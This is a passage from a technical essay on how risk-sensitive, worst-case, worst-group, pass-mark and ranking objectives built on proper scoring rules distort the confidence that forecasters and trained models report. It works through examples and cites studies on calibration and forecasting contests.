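With the log score, S₁(r) − S₀(r) is the logarithm of the report's odds, and the equation has an exact solution:

report odds = (belief odds)^(1/(1 + θ))

This is temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfident classifiers that divides their log odds by a constant, the temperature. Here the temperature is 1 + θ. At θ = 1, a 90% belief (odds of 9) becomes a 75% report (odds of 3). At θ = −0.5, the same belief's odds are squared to 81, and the report is 98.8%. Reporting 75% rather than 90% lowers the expected log score by 0.07 but halves the gap between the scores for a right and a wrong answer.

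With the Brier score, S₁(r) − S₀(r) is 2r − 1, and the equation becomes

r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) · e^(−θ(2r − 1))

| Belief | Log score, θ = −0.5 | Log score, θ = 1 | Brier score, θ = −0.5 | Brier score, θ = 1 | Brier score, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | 55% | 63% | 57% | 55% |
| 70% | 84% | 60% | 75% | 64% | 61% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 75% | 93% | 82% | 76% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 91% | 99.4% | 97% | 94% |

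The two scores differ most at high confidence. The log score divides the log odds, which moves the report far from a confident belief, while the Brier score shifts the log odds by at most θ. In Liu and Saona's example, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the guaranteed score from reporting 50% is better than the honest report once θ exceeds about 2.3. At that point, reporting 63% is better than either.

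All the maps in the table are strictly increasing, so a reader who knows θ can undo them. That stops being true for the log score at θ = −1, where the exponent 1/(1 + θ) is no longer defined. At θ = −1 and below, the best report is 0% or 100%, and the model's beliefs are pooled. Bickel gives the general condition for a convex curve to have an optimum between the extremes, and for this case it reduces to θ > −1. (Bickel's comment on the condition says the forecaster must be "sufficiently risk preferring", but the inequality requires the opposite.)

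The Brier score behaves differently under strongly convex curves. Its best report never reaches 100% unless the belief does, but when θ is below −2, the best report jumps as the belief crosses 50%. At θ = −3, beliefs between 50% and 100% all lead to reports between 93% and 100%. In theory, higher beliefs still lead to higher reports, but rounding to whole percentages would erase most of the differences.

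For questions with more than two possible answers, hedging brings the ratios between probabilities closer to 1. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller give an example with beliefs of 65%, 30% and 5% under the log score at θ = 1. The best reports are proportional to the square roots of these beliefs, which gives 51%, 35% and 14%. The middle probability rises from below an equal share of one third to above it, so hedging does not simply move every probability toward an equal share.

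Splitting the question differently also changes the reports. A forecaster who thinks three candidates are equally likely to win reports one third for each when asked about all three. When asked only whether the first candidate will win, the same forecaster reports 41%, because having only two possible answers pulls the report toward one half.

### The same curve on a sum and on an average

Whether a developer adds the scores or averages them makes no difference for a plain expected score, but it does under a curve. Dividing the total by n before applying an exponential curve turns e^(−θT) into e^(−(θ/n)T), so a risk parameter of θ on the average acts as θ/n on the sum. Liu and Saona make the same point about money, noting that changing the unit of payment changes the numerical value of θ but not the forecaster's preferences.

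The table shows the best report for a belief of 90% with the log score and θ = 1, when the questions are independent.

| Number of questions | Curve applied to the sum | Curve applied to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 75% | 88% |
| 100 | 75% | 89.8% |

Other smooth curves behave similarly when applied to an average. One question changes the average of n scores by at most an amount of order 1/n, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over such a small range. The ratio W₁/W₀ then differs from 1 by roughly [F″/F′] · [S₁(r) − S₀(r)]/n, so using ten times as many questions reduces the distortion to about a tenth. This assumes that the questions are independent and that the curve stays the same as n grows. If a developer makes the curve sharper for larger sets to keep its effect noticeable, the distortion returns.

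### Products, geometric means and betting

Some measures contain a hidden exponential curve. One is the likelihood, the product of the probabilities that a model gave to what happened, which equals e raised to the sum of the model's log scores. Maximizing the expected likelihood therefore means θ = −1. For one question, this is the straight-line payment from the first section, so the best report is 0% or 100%.

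Adding independent questions does not help. If a model is 90% sure of each of ten answers, honest reports give an expected product of 0.14. Reporting 100% each time raises it to 0.35, because the product is one if all ten answers are right, which has probability 0.35, and zero otherwise. As questions are added, the reports that maximize the expected product become more likely to earn zero.

The n-th root of the product is the geometric mean. Taking the root divides the exponent by n, so θ is −1/n and the odds of the best report are the belief's odds raised to the power n/(n − 1). For a belief of 90%, the best report is 98.8% with two questions, 92% with ten and 90.2% with a hundred. With ten questions, honest reports now give an expected geometric mean of 0.74, and reports of 100% still give 0.35.

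*Reduced Perplexity* (2016) recommends the geometric mean of the reported probabilities as a measure of forecast accuracy. It is safe for comparing two models on one set of answered questions, because it always ranks them as their total log scores do. But averaging geometric means over many small sets, or training a model on them, encourages extremized reports, because the exponential is applied before the average over outcomes is taken. Perplexity, a common measure of language models for which lower is better, is the reciprocal of the geometric mean, so the two measures rank models the same way on any single set. Averaging perplexities has the opposite effect on reports, making them less extreme. With sets of ten questions, it corresponds to θ = 1/10, and a belief of 90% is best reported as 88%.

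Gamblers face the same choice between a product and its root. *Gambling and Rényi Divergence* (Bleuler, Lapidoth and Pfister, 2019) considers a gambler who stakes all their wealth on each horse race, divided among the horses. Each race multiplies the gambler's wealth by the fraction placed on the winner times the bookmaker's odds on that horse. If the odds are the same for every horse, the logarithm of this factor is the log score of the fractions plus a constant. A gambler who maximizes expected wealth puts everything on one horse, just as a model that maximizes the expected product reports 100%. J. L. Kelly had observed that over many independent races the growth rate of wealth converges to the expected logarithm of the factor, which a gambler maximizes by betting in proportion to their beliefs.

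Between and beyond these cases, Bleuler and colleagues maximize (1/β) ln E[Sᵝ], where S is the factor by which wealth grows. When the odds are the same for every outcome and β is below 1, the best bet on each outcome is proportional to its believed probability raised to the power 1/(1 − β). Setting β = −θ gives the temperature-scaling formula, extended to any number of outcomes.

Kelly's result applies in the limit of many races. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) considers a finite number of races, where the gambler must trade the growth of wealth against the probability of success. This trade-off converges to Kelly's answer as the number of races increases. The best report under the geometric mean converges similarly, falling from 92% with ten questions to 90.2% with a hundred.

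Other averages of the reported probabilities reward misreporting even on a long test. *Applying the Decisiveness and Robustness Metrics to Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) uses two of them alongside the geometric mean. "Decisiveness" is the arithmetic mean of the probabilities given to the correct classes. "Robustness" raises each of these probabilities to the power −2/3, averages the results and undoes the power, which makes it very sensitive to probabilities near zero. Both measures apply a curve to each question's score before averaging, so adding questions does not remove the distortion. On a long test, a model that maximized decisiveness would report 0% or 100%, and one that maximized robustness would raise its odds to the power 3/5, reporting 79% when its belief is 90%. *Reduced Perplexity* uses the two means to gauge how much a set of forecasts fluctuates around the geometric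 mean. This use gives no incentive to misreport as long as nobody trains a model on the two means.

### Which report a concave curve pulls toward

A concave curve favors a smaller gap between the scores for the two outcomes, so it pulls reports toward the value where those scores are equal. The usual scoring rules give equal scores at 50%, which is why hedging moves reports toward 50%. If a rule gave equal scores at a different value, the curve would pull reports toward that value instead.

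Under the RLCR reward, which is correctness minus the Brier loss, a right answer earns 2r more than a wrong one at stated confidence r, so the gap closes at 0%. If a developer applied an exponential curve with θ = 1 to the sum of these rewards, and the answers stayed the same, every confidence strictly between 0% and 100% would drop. A model with a belief of 70% would report 47%, compared with 64% if the same curve were applied to the Brier score alone. With a belief of 30%, it would report 22%, compared with 36% under the Brier score. The model would look systematically underconfident, and stretching its reports away from 50% would be the wrong correction.

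When scores are measured relative to a crowd's, a concave curve pulls reports toward the crowd's forecast instead of toward 50%. Suppose a site pays a forecaster's log score minus the log score of the crowd's fixed forecast. A forecaster who copies the crowd earns zero whatever happens. Under an exponential curve, the log odds of the best report are a weighted average of the forecaster's own log odds and the crowd's, with weights 1/(1 + θ) and θ/(1 + θ). At θ = 1, a forecaster with a belief of 90% reports 82% if the crowd says 70%, and 94% if the crowd says 97%. The second report is further from 50% than the belief, even though the curve is concave. Bleuler and colleagues' formula gives the same result for horse races with unequal odds, where cautious gamblers move their bets toward the probabilities implied by the bookmaker's odds.

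### Other curves and related questions

The other questions always cancel out only when the curve is a straight line or an exponential. Under any other curve, the value of one more point depends on how many points the model expects from the rest of the set. With a squared total of Brier scores and a belief of 60%, the best report is 80% for a single question, but 61% if nine other, independent questions are expected to bring in 7 points in total. Even adding the same constant to every score can change the best report, as Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show for curves under which risk aversion rises or falls with the total.

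Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, describe it as well known that if independent background risks never affect preferences based on the expected value of a curve, the curve must be exponential. They then drop the requirement that the objective be the expected value of a single curve, and consider every way of summarizing an uncertain total by one number that rises when the total improves and adds up across independent parts. They prove that every such summary is a weighted average of exponential certainty equivalents with different values of θ, including the mean and the lowest and highest possible totals. An objective that gave half its weight to the mean and half to the certainty equivalent at θ = 1 would therefore also let a model choose each report separately, as long as the questions were independent.

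Even this no longer holds when the questions are dependent. Mu and colleagues note that when the parts of a total are related, only the expectation of the total is still the sum of the parts' expectations. Under an exponential curve, the points from the other questions no longer cancel, because their distribution differs between the two outcomes.

With two questions, a belief of 70% in each answer, the log score and θ = 1, the best report depends on how the outcomes are related. It is 60% for both answers if the outcomes are independent, 57% if both answers depend on the same fact and so are right or wrong together, and 64% if the model knows that at most one is wrong. The effect grows with the number of questions. For ten answers with a belief of 90% each, the best report under a summed log score is 75% if the outcomes are independent but 55% if all ten rest on one fact. Averaging the scores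 instead raises these reports to 88% and 75%. The second stays lower because averaging does not reduce a risk that all ten answers share.

Related questions can also make a model overstate its confidence under a curve that makes it hedge on independent questions. Suppose a model forecasts a storm, which it believes is 60% likely, and the departure of four flights. Without a storm, all four flights are certain to leave. In a storm, each has an even chance of leaving, so the model's belief for each flight is 70%. With the log score and θ = 1, the model would report 55% for the storm if that were the only question. In the full set, the flight forecasts tend to score badly when there is a storm, so extra points are worth more in that case. The model therefore gains by raising its storm forecast, which scores better if the storm comes, and its best report is 66%.

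So for curves in general, no single rule maps beliefs to reports. To recover the 60% belief from the reported 66% for the storm, a reader would need to know the curve, the other questions and the model's beliefs about how the questions are connected. Benchmarks often contain clusters of connected questions, such as several about one election or one document.

### How large the distortions are

Bickel calculated the distortion for exponential curves and concluded that it is usually small. To compare scores fairly, he rescaled each so that full confidence in the right answer earns 1 and an even split earns 0. He expressed the forecaster's risk tolerance, the reciprocal of θ, in the same units. The best reports fell short of the forecaster's belief by up to about 20 percentage points at a risk tolerance of 1, and by less than 4 points at a risk tolerance of 10.

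He also found that the log score was the least affected over a wide range of cases, although it has no lower bound. The log score distorts more than the Brier score at the same θ in the table above, but his result differs because the rescaling multiplies the Brier score by 4 and the log score by only 1.44. After rescaling, at a risk tolerance of 1, a belief of 90% becomes a report of 71% under the log score and 68% under the Brier score. The Brier score still distorts less for beliefs very close to 0% or 100%.

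For two outcomes, Bickel's limit for keeping every log-score distortion below 3 points corresponds to θ = 0.14. A person with a risk tolerance of $10,000 would reach that limit when the log score was multiplied by $1,400, far more than an experiment would normally pay. But the size of the distortion depends heavily on the curve. Bickel also cites a 1971 calculation by Murphy and Winkler, using a quadratic curve and the quadratic score, in which the best report for a belief of 90% was 64%.

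Bickel's reassurance rests on stakes that are small compared with what people can bear to lose. Training has no such outside standard, because the developer chooses both the curve and the scale of the scores. An exponential curve with θ = 1 applied to the average of 100 independent log scores has an effective θ of 0.01, well within his limit. The same curve applied to their sum exceeds the limit by a factor of about seven.

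Experiments with people give the theory some support. Bickel describes a 1973 study by Jensen and Peterson in which the choice among the quadratic, spherical and log scores made little difference, but subjects tended to give the most likely answer a lower probability when the payments were steeper. Steeper payments have the same effect as a larger θ, so the theory predicts this shift for people who dislike risk.

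In an experiment by Palfrey and Wang, subjects paid by quadratic or log scores gave forecasts that seemed better calibrated than those of subjects with linear payments. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller point out that this result is hard to interpret, because the proper scores may have encouraged honesty, but hedging may also have concealed overreaction to new information. For example, a forecaster may feel 90% sure of answers that are right only 75% of the time. If they hedge optimally under the log score with θ = 1, they will report 75% and look perfectly calibrated.

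## Scoring by the worst case

Developers sometimes care more about a model's worst results than about its average. The most extreme way to act on this is to judge reports by the lowest score they could receive. Liu and Saona note that an exponential curve approaches this rule as its risk parameter θ grows. Under the Brier score, the best response is then to report 50% on every question, which guarantees a score of 0.75 but gives the reader no information about which answers are more likely to be right.

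Three less extreme objectives are also called "worst case". The table shows the best reports under each for two independent questions with beliefs of 60% and 95%.

| Objective | Best reports |
|---|---|
| Expected score of the worst question | 57% and 57% |
| Average score over the worst half of outcomes, question by question | 50% and 90% |
| Lowest expected score among groups, with each question as its own group | 60% and 95% |

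Only the last objective averages over outcomes before it looks for the worst case, and it alone leaves honest reports optimal.

### The worst question

Suppose a model answers n independent questions and is scored by the lowest of its n Brier scores. Its beliefs that its answers are right are p₁ to pₙ. We can assume each is at least one half, because for any lower belief we can use the model's belief and report for "this answer is wrong" instead. With reports of 50% or more, a right answer scores at least 0.75 and a wrong one at most 0.75.

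Suppose one report is higher than all the others. If that answer is right, some other question has a lower score, so the highest report doesn't affect the reward. If the answer is wrong, its score is the lowest and determines the reward. The model therefore gains by lowering that report to match the next highest. The same argument then applies to those two reports together, and so on until all n reports are equal.

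Second, find the best common report r. The lowest score is 1 − (1 − r)² if every answer is right and 1 − r² otherwise. Writing P for the product p₁p₂…pₙ, the probability that every answer is right, the expected reward is

P[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − P)[1 − r²]

This is the expected Brier score of a single forecast with belief P, so the best report is r = P, or 50% if P is below one half. Reporting less than 50% on a question would not help, because it would favor the less likely outcome.

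For beliefs of 60% and 95%, the product is 0.57. Reporting 57% twice gives an expected worst score of 0.755, while honest reports give 0.727, less than the 0.75 guaranteed by reporting 50% twice. If every belief is 90%, the best report is 81% with two questions, 59% with five and 50% with seven or more. If every belief is 99%, the best report is 50% once there are 69 questions. On a benchmark of ordinary length, training with this score would therefore favor reporting 50% on every question.

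This is pooling, so a reader can't recover the separate beliefs. The 57% is an honest forecast of the chance that both answers are right, rather than the chance that a particular one is.

The result holds for every strictly proper score that treats the two outcomes alike, including the log score. It also extends to related questions if P is the probability that all the favored answers are right. If ten answers rest on one fact and the model believes each with 90% confidence, all ten are right with probability 90%, so honest reports are optimal. If the ten are independent, the best report is 50%. An exponential curve on the total does the opposite and distorts reports more when the answers share a risk.

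RLCR's reward is correctness minus the Brier loss, so a right answer never scores lower than a wrong one, even at a confidence of 0%. This removes the 50% floor, and the best common report is P, the probability that every answer is right. For ten independent answers, each believed 90% likely to be right, P is about 35%.

### The average of the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average score over the worst fraction α of outcomes. It equals the ordinary average at α = 1 and approaches the worst case, the lowest possible score, as α falls to 0.

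For a single question with a belief p of at least one half, the best report follows from the definition. A wrong answer is the worse outcome and has probability 1 − p. If 1 − p is smaller than α, the worst fraction α includes every case in which the answer is wrong, plus enough right ones to fill it up. Wrong answers make up a share (1 − p)/α of that fraction, so CVaR is the expected score of a forecaster whose belief is 1 − (1 − p)/α. The best report is therefore

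r = the larger of ½ and 1 − (1 − p)/α

In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) describe CVaR equivalently as the worst expectation over all reweightings that multiply no outcome's probability by more than 1/α. At α = 0.5, a 10% chance of being wrong counts as 20%, so a model that is 90% confident reports 80%.

| Belief | α = 0.8 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.2 |
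|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| 90% | 88% | 80% | 50% |
| 95% | 94% | 90% | 75% |
| 99% | 98.8% | 98% | 95% |

A reader who knows α can undo the hedging for reports above 50%, but every belief between α/2 and 1 − α/2 produces a report of exactly 50%. A different per-question score would not recover most of these beliefs. When both outcomes have a probability of at least α, the worst fraction α contains only the lower-scoring outcome, so CVaR equals the lower of the two scores and no longer depends on the belief. At α = 0.2, the same reports would be optimal for a model with a belief of 25% and one with a belief of 75%, under any score. Liu and Saona prove a similar limit for exponential curves, where a score that keeps honesty optimal at every positive θ can reveal little more than which outcome the forecaster considers more likely.

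### Pooling the outcomes of many questions

Löhr and colleagues prefer to take the worst fraction α from all questions and outcomes together, because averaging a separate CVaR for each patient would let small errors on most patients offset large errors on a few. Computing a separate CVaR for each question also requires its distribution of outcomes, but most training questions have only one recorded outcome.

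In the pooled version, all questions share one threshold, and losses below it don't count. Löhr and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the honest report is not optimal on a question where the loss is above the threshold for one outcome and below it for the other. Once the loss for a right answer reaches the threshold, reporting more confidence doesn't improve the score if the answer is right, but still worsens it if the answer is wrong. In their example with the log loss and a threshold of 0.5, any belief of 80% or higher becomes a report of 61%.

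Beliefs between 50% and the cap remain honest. This is nearly the reverse of the separate version, which moves uncertain reports to 50% and leaves the most confident ones almost unchanged. For a large set of independent questions, with all beliefs stated for the favored side, minimizing over the threshold as well gives the cap c as the solution of

average of min[1, (1 − p)/(1 − c)] = α

Suppose a model's belief is 60% on half of the questions and 90% on the other half. At α = 0.7, the cap is 75%, so the best reports are 60% and 75%. Applying CVaR to each question separately gives reports of 50% and 86%.

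The reports become useless when α is at most twice the model's average chance of being wrong, because the best report is then 50% on every question. This threshold is the left side of the same equation at c = ½. For example, a model that expects to get a tenth of its answers wrong would report 50% on every question at any α up to 0.2. Löhr and colleagues use α levels of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2 in one of their experiments.

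Developers also use CVaR to fine-tune language models, but there the randomness comes from the model's responses. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, take the worst fraction of possible responses to each prompt, then average over prompts. They designed this method to prevent rare harmful responses, not to train confidence reports.

### The worst group

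Average scores and overall calibration can hide poor results on one kind of question. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model reports 80% confidence on each of four questions, split into two groups. Its chances of being right are 60% and 70% in the first group, and 90% and 100% in the second. The model's confidence is calibrated overall, but too high in the first group and too low in the second.

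A developer could respond by rewarding the lowest expected score among the groups. If the model's reports on one group don't restrict its reports on another, honest reports stay optimal, because they maximize every group's expected score and therefore the lowest one. In the example, honest reports raise the first group's expected Brier score from 0.75 to 0.775 and the second group's from 0.93 to 0.955.

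But honest reports are not the only optimal ones. Once the first group's score has reached 0.775, the model could report anything from 53% to 100% on the second group without changing the lowest score. So the objective is proper but not strictly proper, and it doesn't correct the underconfidence in the second group.

Training methods reduce this problem somewhat. The standard algorithm, from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), keeps a weight for each group and gradually shifts weight toward groups with high losses. The other groups still influence the model unless their weights have shrunk to nearly zero.

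### Hidden groups, small groups and groups defined by outcomes

Honest reports can stop being optimal if the model cannot treat the groups separately, either because it lacks the capacity or because it cannot tell which group a question belongs to. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) describes a setup in which the model has no group labels at test time. The objective amounts to doing well under every possible mixture of the groups, and the worst mixture is a single group.

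Suppose a model cannot distinguish two equally common groups of questions, and it gets 90% right in one and 60% right in the other. Its calibrated confidence across both groups is 75%. Reporting 60%, the right value for the harder group, maximizes the lower of the two group scores, so the model would be underconfident by 15 points overall.

Small groups cause a different problem because a developer sees each group's average score on a limited number of questions, not its expected score. If the reward is the lowest observed average, the minimum is again taken before the expectation. Suppose the model's belief is 90% on every question and the groups are equally large. By the same algebra as for the worst question, the best report is 100% minus the expected error rate of the group with the most errors, or 50%, whichever is higher.

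| Questions per group | Two groups | Ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 50% |
| 10 | 85% | 74% |
| 100 | 88% | 85% |

With one question per group, this is the worst-question result. The distortion shrinks as the groups grow, but it is still about five points with ten groups of 100 questions. Picking the worst group again in each small training batch would therefore reward hedging. Weights that change slowly average out much of the noise.

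Noise also makes the worst group look worse than it is. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) studied image classifiers that output sets of labels meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. With a separate threshold for each of four groups, the sets contained the right label 90.2% of the time on average, but the rate in the worst group was 1.8 to 4.5 points lower. They found that chance alone would produce a gap of about this size.

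The argument for honest reports also requires groups that don't depend on the outcomes. Suppose a developer sorts forecasts into those where the event happened and those where it did not, then rewards the lower of the two average scores. This weights the two outcomes differently and so multiplies the odds of every report by a constant. If the model has the same belief about every event, its best report is 50%, whatever that belief is. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) also points out that when groups may depend on outcomes, forecasts that are calibrated within every group might not exist. For instance, in a group of wrong answers, only a report of 0% is calibrated.

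### Calibration after worst-group training

*Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) uses worst-task objectives to train language models for reasoning. The calibration measurements below come from classifiers, which output probabilities directly, so they are only indirect evidence about the confidence a language model states in words.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 training methods on 12 data sets. The Waterbirds data set contains pictures of land and water birds, usually against a background that matches the bird. Each group combines a type of bird with a type of background, so the groups depend partly on the outcome. The second data set in the table, CXRMultisite, contains chest X-rays. For this data set, the methods had only the classes to use as groups, so the groups depended entirely on the outcome.

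| Training objective | Calibration error, Waterbirds | Calibration error, CXRMultisite |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 12.9 points | 0.3 points |
| Worst group | 9.1 points | 13.5 points |
| CVaR | 8.2 points | 0.9 points |

The X-ray result fits the theory. The rarer class makes up about 1.5% of the data, so giving both classes equal weight would multiply the reported odds of that class by about 66, turning a belief of 1.5% into a report of 50%. Training may not reach equal weights, but any shift toward them makes the model overstate the rarer class's probability.

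On Waterbirds, both worst-case methods improved calibration, probably because they emphasize unusual combinations of bird and background, which discourages the model from relying on the background. A model that does rely on it is overconfident on the test pictures, where the link between bird and background is much weaker. Mixup, which blends training examples and has no worst-case objective, reduced calibration error further, to 7.0 points.

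Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower calibration error, meaning they were better calibrated. They describe this negative correlation as a trade-off, but the two measures tended to improve together.

*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defined groups by age, sex, or race and ethnicity, none of which depends on the outcome. The main task was to predict deaths in hospital from the records of 212,140 patients. Worst-group training rarely improved on ordinary training. It slightly improved calibration for patients aged 75 to 90, but when the groups were age bands it also increased calibration errors, particularly for younger patients.

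The slack in the objective could explain this pattern. About 4.1% of the oldest patients died, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 45. A forecaster who knew only these rates would have an expected log loss of 0.17 for the older group and 0.04 for the younger one. The older group would have the worst loss even if the forecasts were honest, and the forecaster could report a 14% risk of death for every younger patient without changing the worst-group loss.

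Pfohl and colleagues note that raw losses are hard to compare between groups with different death rates. One of their variants subtracts the part of each group's loss that is due to its death rate. Among the worst-group methods, this variant did the least damage when the groups were age bands. They also caution that they mostly tested high-capacity models on large data sets, so they may have missed benefits for smaller models or smaller samples.

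Adjusting the outputs separately for each group may do more than changing the training objective. In Octadion and colleagues' experiments, the choice of training method changed worst-group coverage by up to 36 points when all groups shared one threshold, but by at most 2.4 points when each group had its own. However, Manggala and colleagues warn that recalibrating a language model's confidence separately for each group can overfit when the groups are small, and they propose a method that first learns a correction across groups.

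## Pass marks and rankings

A pass mark gives a fixed reward if the total score reaches a set level, and nothing otherwise. If a model's expected total is above the mark, it fails only after an unusually bad run, so it gains by hedging, which lowers its expected score but narrows the spread of possible totals. If its expected total is below the mark, it passes only after an unusually good run, so it gains by extremizing, which widens the spread. A cutoff on a single question, as in the abstention tests, creates neither incentive.

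### One belief and one report

Suppose a model answers n independent questions, believes each answer is right with the same probability p above one half, and states the same report r each time, also above one half. It passes if its mean Brier loss is at most c. When a share x of the answers is wrong, the mean loss is

(1 − x)(1 − r)² + xr² = (1 − r)² + x(2r − 1)

so the model passes if

x ≤ [c − (1 − r)²]/(2r − 1)

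The right side is the share of wrong answers the model can afford, and the belief p does not appear in it. The belief determines how many errors the model is likely to make, while the report determines only how many it can afford. The best report is therefore the one that allows the most errors, whatever the model believes. Setting the derivative to zero gives

r(1 − r) = c

A model that honestly reported this belief would have an expected loss equal to the pass mark. For c = 0.15, the best report is 81.6%, which allows 18.4% of the answers to be wrong. The table shows the effect on a test of 100 questions.

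| Belief | Report | Errors allowed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% (honest) | 17 | 99.0% |
| 90% | 81.6% | 18 | 99.5% |
| 75% | 75% (honest) | 17 | 3.8% |
| 75% | 81.6% | 18 | 6.3% |
| 70% | 70% (honest) | 15 | 0.04% |
| 70% | 81.6% | 18 | 0.45% |

Hedging halves the first model's chance of failing. Extremizing makes the third model eleven times as likely to pass, though it still almost never does. All three models report 81.6%, so a reader can infer the pass mark from the report but not the model's belief. Nearby reports work equally well, since any whole percentage from 78% to 86% allows the same 18 errors.

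### Why more questions do not help

With more questions, the model's error rate varies less around its expected value. The reduction is the same whatever confidence the model reports, so the best report is still the one that allows the most errors. On a test of 400 questions with the same pass mark, the model with a belief of 90% can make up to 70 errors and still pass if it reports 90%, or 73 if it reports 81.6%. Its chance of failing is about two in a million in the first case and two in ten million in the second.

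So the best report stays the same, but many other reports do almost as well. On that test, any report from 70% to 100% would pass more than 99.9% of the time, so training on such a reward would hardly push the reports in any direction, including toward honesty.

When the mark is close to the model's expected total, the push is much stronger but the distortion is smaller. If the model's belief is 80%, a mark within two standard deviations of the total it would expect from honest reports moves the best report by up to 10 percentage points on a test of 100 questions, but by less than 3 on a test of 1,000. The distortion shrinks as the test grows if the developer keeps adjusting the mark to the model's current level, but persists however long the test is if the mark stays a fixed distance per question from the model's ability.

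### Mixed beliefs and varied reports

Real tests mix easy and hard questions. The total over a large set of independent questions is roughly normal, so the best reports maximize the expected lead over the mark divided by the standard deviation of the total. Setting the derivative to zero for each report gives

r − ½ = (p − ½)/[1 + 2λp(1 − p)]

Here λ is the expected lead over the mark divided by the variance of the total, both calculated at the best reports. It is positive when the model is ahead of the mark and negative when it is behind. Suppose half the beliefs are 95% and half are 75%, so honest reports have an expected loss of 0.1175. The best reports are then 91% and 68% if the mark is 0.15, and 97% and 79% if it is a stricter 0.10.

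Different beliefs within one test now lead to different reports, and a reader who knows λ can usually undo the distortion. But λ depends on the whole set of questions, so the same belief leads to a different report on another test. If the model is far enough behind, the formula gives values above 100% for some confident beliefs, and the model reports 100% for all of them.

On a very short test, a model can sometimes improve its chance of passing by reporting different confidence on questions where its belief is the same. Suppose a model is 60% confident in each of two answers, and its mean loss must not exceed 0.125. If it honestly reports 60% for both, it never passes, because the mean loss is 0.16 even when both answers are right. If it reports a higher number for both, such as 70%, it passes only if both are right, which has a probability of 36%. But if it reports 100% on one question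 and 50% on the other, it passes whenever the first answer is right, which has a probability of 60%.

### Rankings are pass marks set by rivals

To come first, a forecaster has to beat the best rival's total, which therefore acts as a pass mark. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event and two forecasters, who believe it has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening. If both report honestly, the 80% forecaster wins only if the event does not happen, which that forecaster considers 20% likely. Reporting more than 90% would instead let that forecaster win if the event happens, which they consider 80% likely.

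In *Probability elicitation, scoring rules, and competition among forecasters* (2007), Lichtendahl and Winkler modeled this kind of rivalry, with forecasters who care about both a proper score and beating someone else. They found that these forecasters should typically exaggerate toward 0% or 100%, which can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident. A reader who knows about the rivalry and adjusts for it can still get calibrated probabilities, so the distortion may be at least partly reversible.

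With more questions, the direction depends on who is ahead and what the rivals report. A leader gains by moving toward the rival's report, while a forecaster who is behind gains by moving away from it. The leader's incentive is like that of a concave curve on relative scores, which moves reports toward the crowd's forecast.

Contestants do act on this. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won the 2017 contest for predicting college basketball games on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. He modeled the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the submission with the best chance of a top-five finish. Witkowski and colleagues point out that this hurts the organizer, both by distorting the forecasts and by diverting the contestant's effort from predicting events to predicting rivals.

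Sempere and Lawsen used simulations to estimate the gain from distorting forecasts. Their forecaster knew the true distribution of every outcome and competed with 30 others over five questions about continuous quantities. With honest forecasts, this forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting one forecast raised that to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. These gains are probably somewhat overestimated, because they come from the best of many distortions, each tried in 5,000 simulated contests. In contests of about ten questions or more, distorting a single forecast helped much less.

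### Do many events restore honesty?

That last result fits a common belief among forecasters that strategy matters only in short contests. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) cite Aldous (2019), who wrote that honesty is best in the long run. They found that nobody had analyzed strategy in forecasting contests with more than one event, and constructed a case in which the belief is false.

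In their example, each event has a probability of either 10% or 90%, and the two are equally likely. One forecaster knows which it is, while the rivals have no information and believe 50%. The highest total Brier score wins. Rivals who report honestly have a mean loss of 0.25 whatever the outcomes, so the informed forecaster faces a pass mark of c = 0.25. The likelier outcome of each event counts as the informed forecaster's answer. Honest reports of 90% confidence win if fewer than 30% of these answers are wrong, while hedged reports of 70% win if fewer than 40% are. The hedged reports therefore win in every case where the honest ones do, and in some others.

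Monroe and colleagues prove this for reports that are only approximately honest. Their theorem requires more than 21 events and a large enough gap between what the informed forecaster and the rivals know. With a belief of 90% and at least 32 events, reporting 70% is strictly better than any set of reports within a root-mean-square distance of 0.04 from the beliefs, as long as the rivals' reports are also that close to their own beliefs. So the contest has no equilibrium in which everyone is approximately honest, however many events there are.

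The theorem shows that hedging is better, but the gain can be small. With 32 events, honest reports of 90% beat the uninformed rivals 99.92% of the time, and reports of 70% raise this to 99.999%. Hedging helps more when the informed forecaster knows only slightly more than the rivals. If the forecaster believes each of 100 events is 60% likely and faces one rival who always reports 50%, honest reports win outright 82% of the time and tie another 5%. Reports of 55% win 94% of the time, and reports of 51% win 97%. The best report, by the formula r(1 − r) = 0.25, is as close to 50% as possible without reaching it.

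Rivals who expected this would not stay at 50%, and the equilibrium is unknown for more than two events. Monroe and colleagues solved two small cases with two forecasters. With one event, the informed forecaster reports certainty in the likelier outcome, and the other picks 0% or 100% at random. If the informed forecaster's belief is 90%, they win 70% of the time and the other wins 30%. With two events and a belief of 60%, the informed forecaster never reports the honest 60%. They report 50% on both events three eighths of the time, and otherwise report certainty on one event and 50% on the other, the same trick that beat the two-question pass mark above.

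### When contestants are nearly honest

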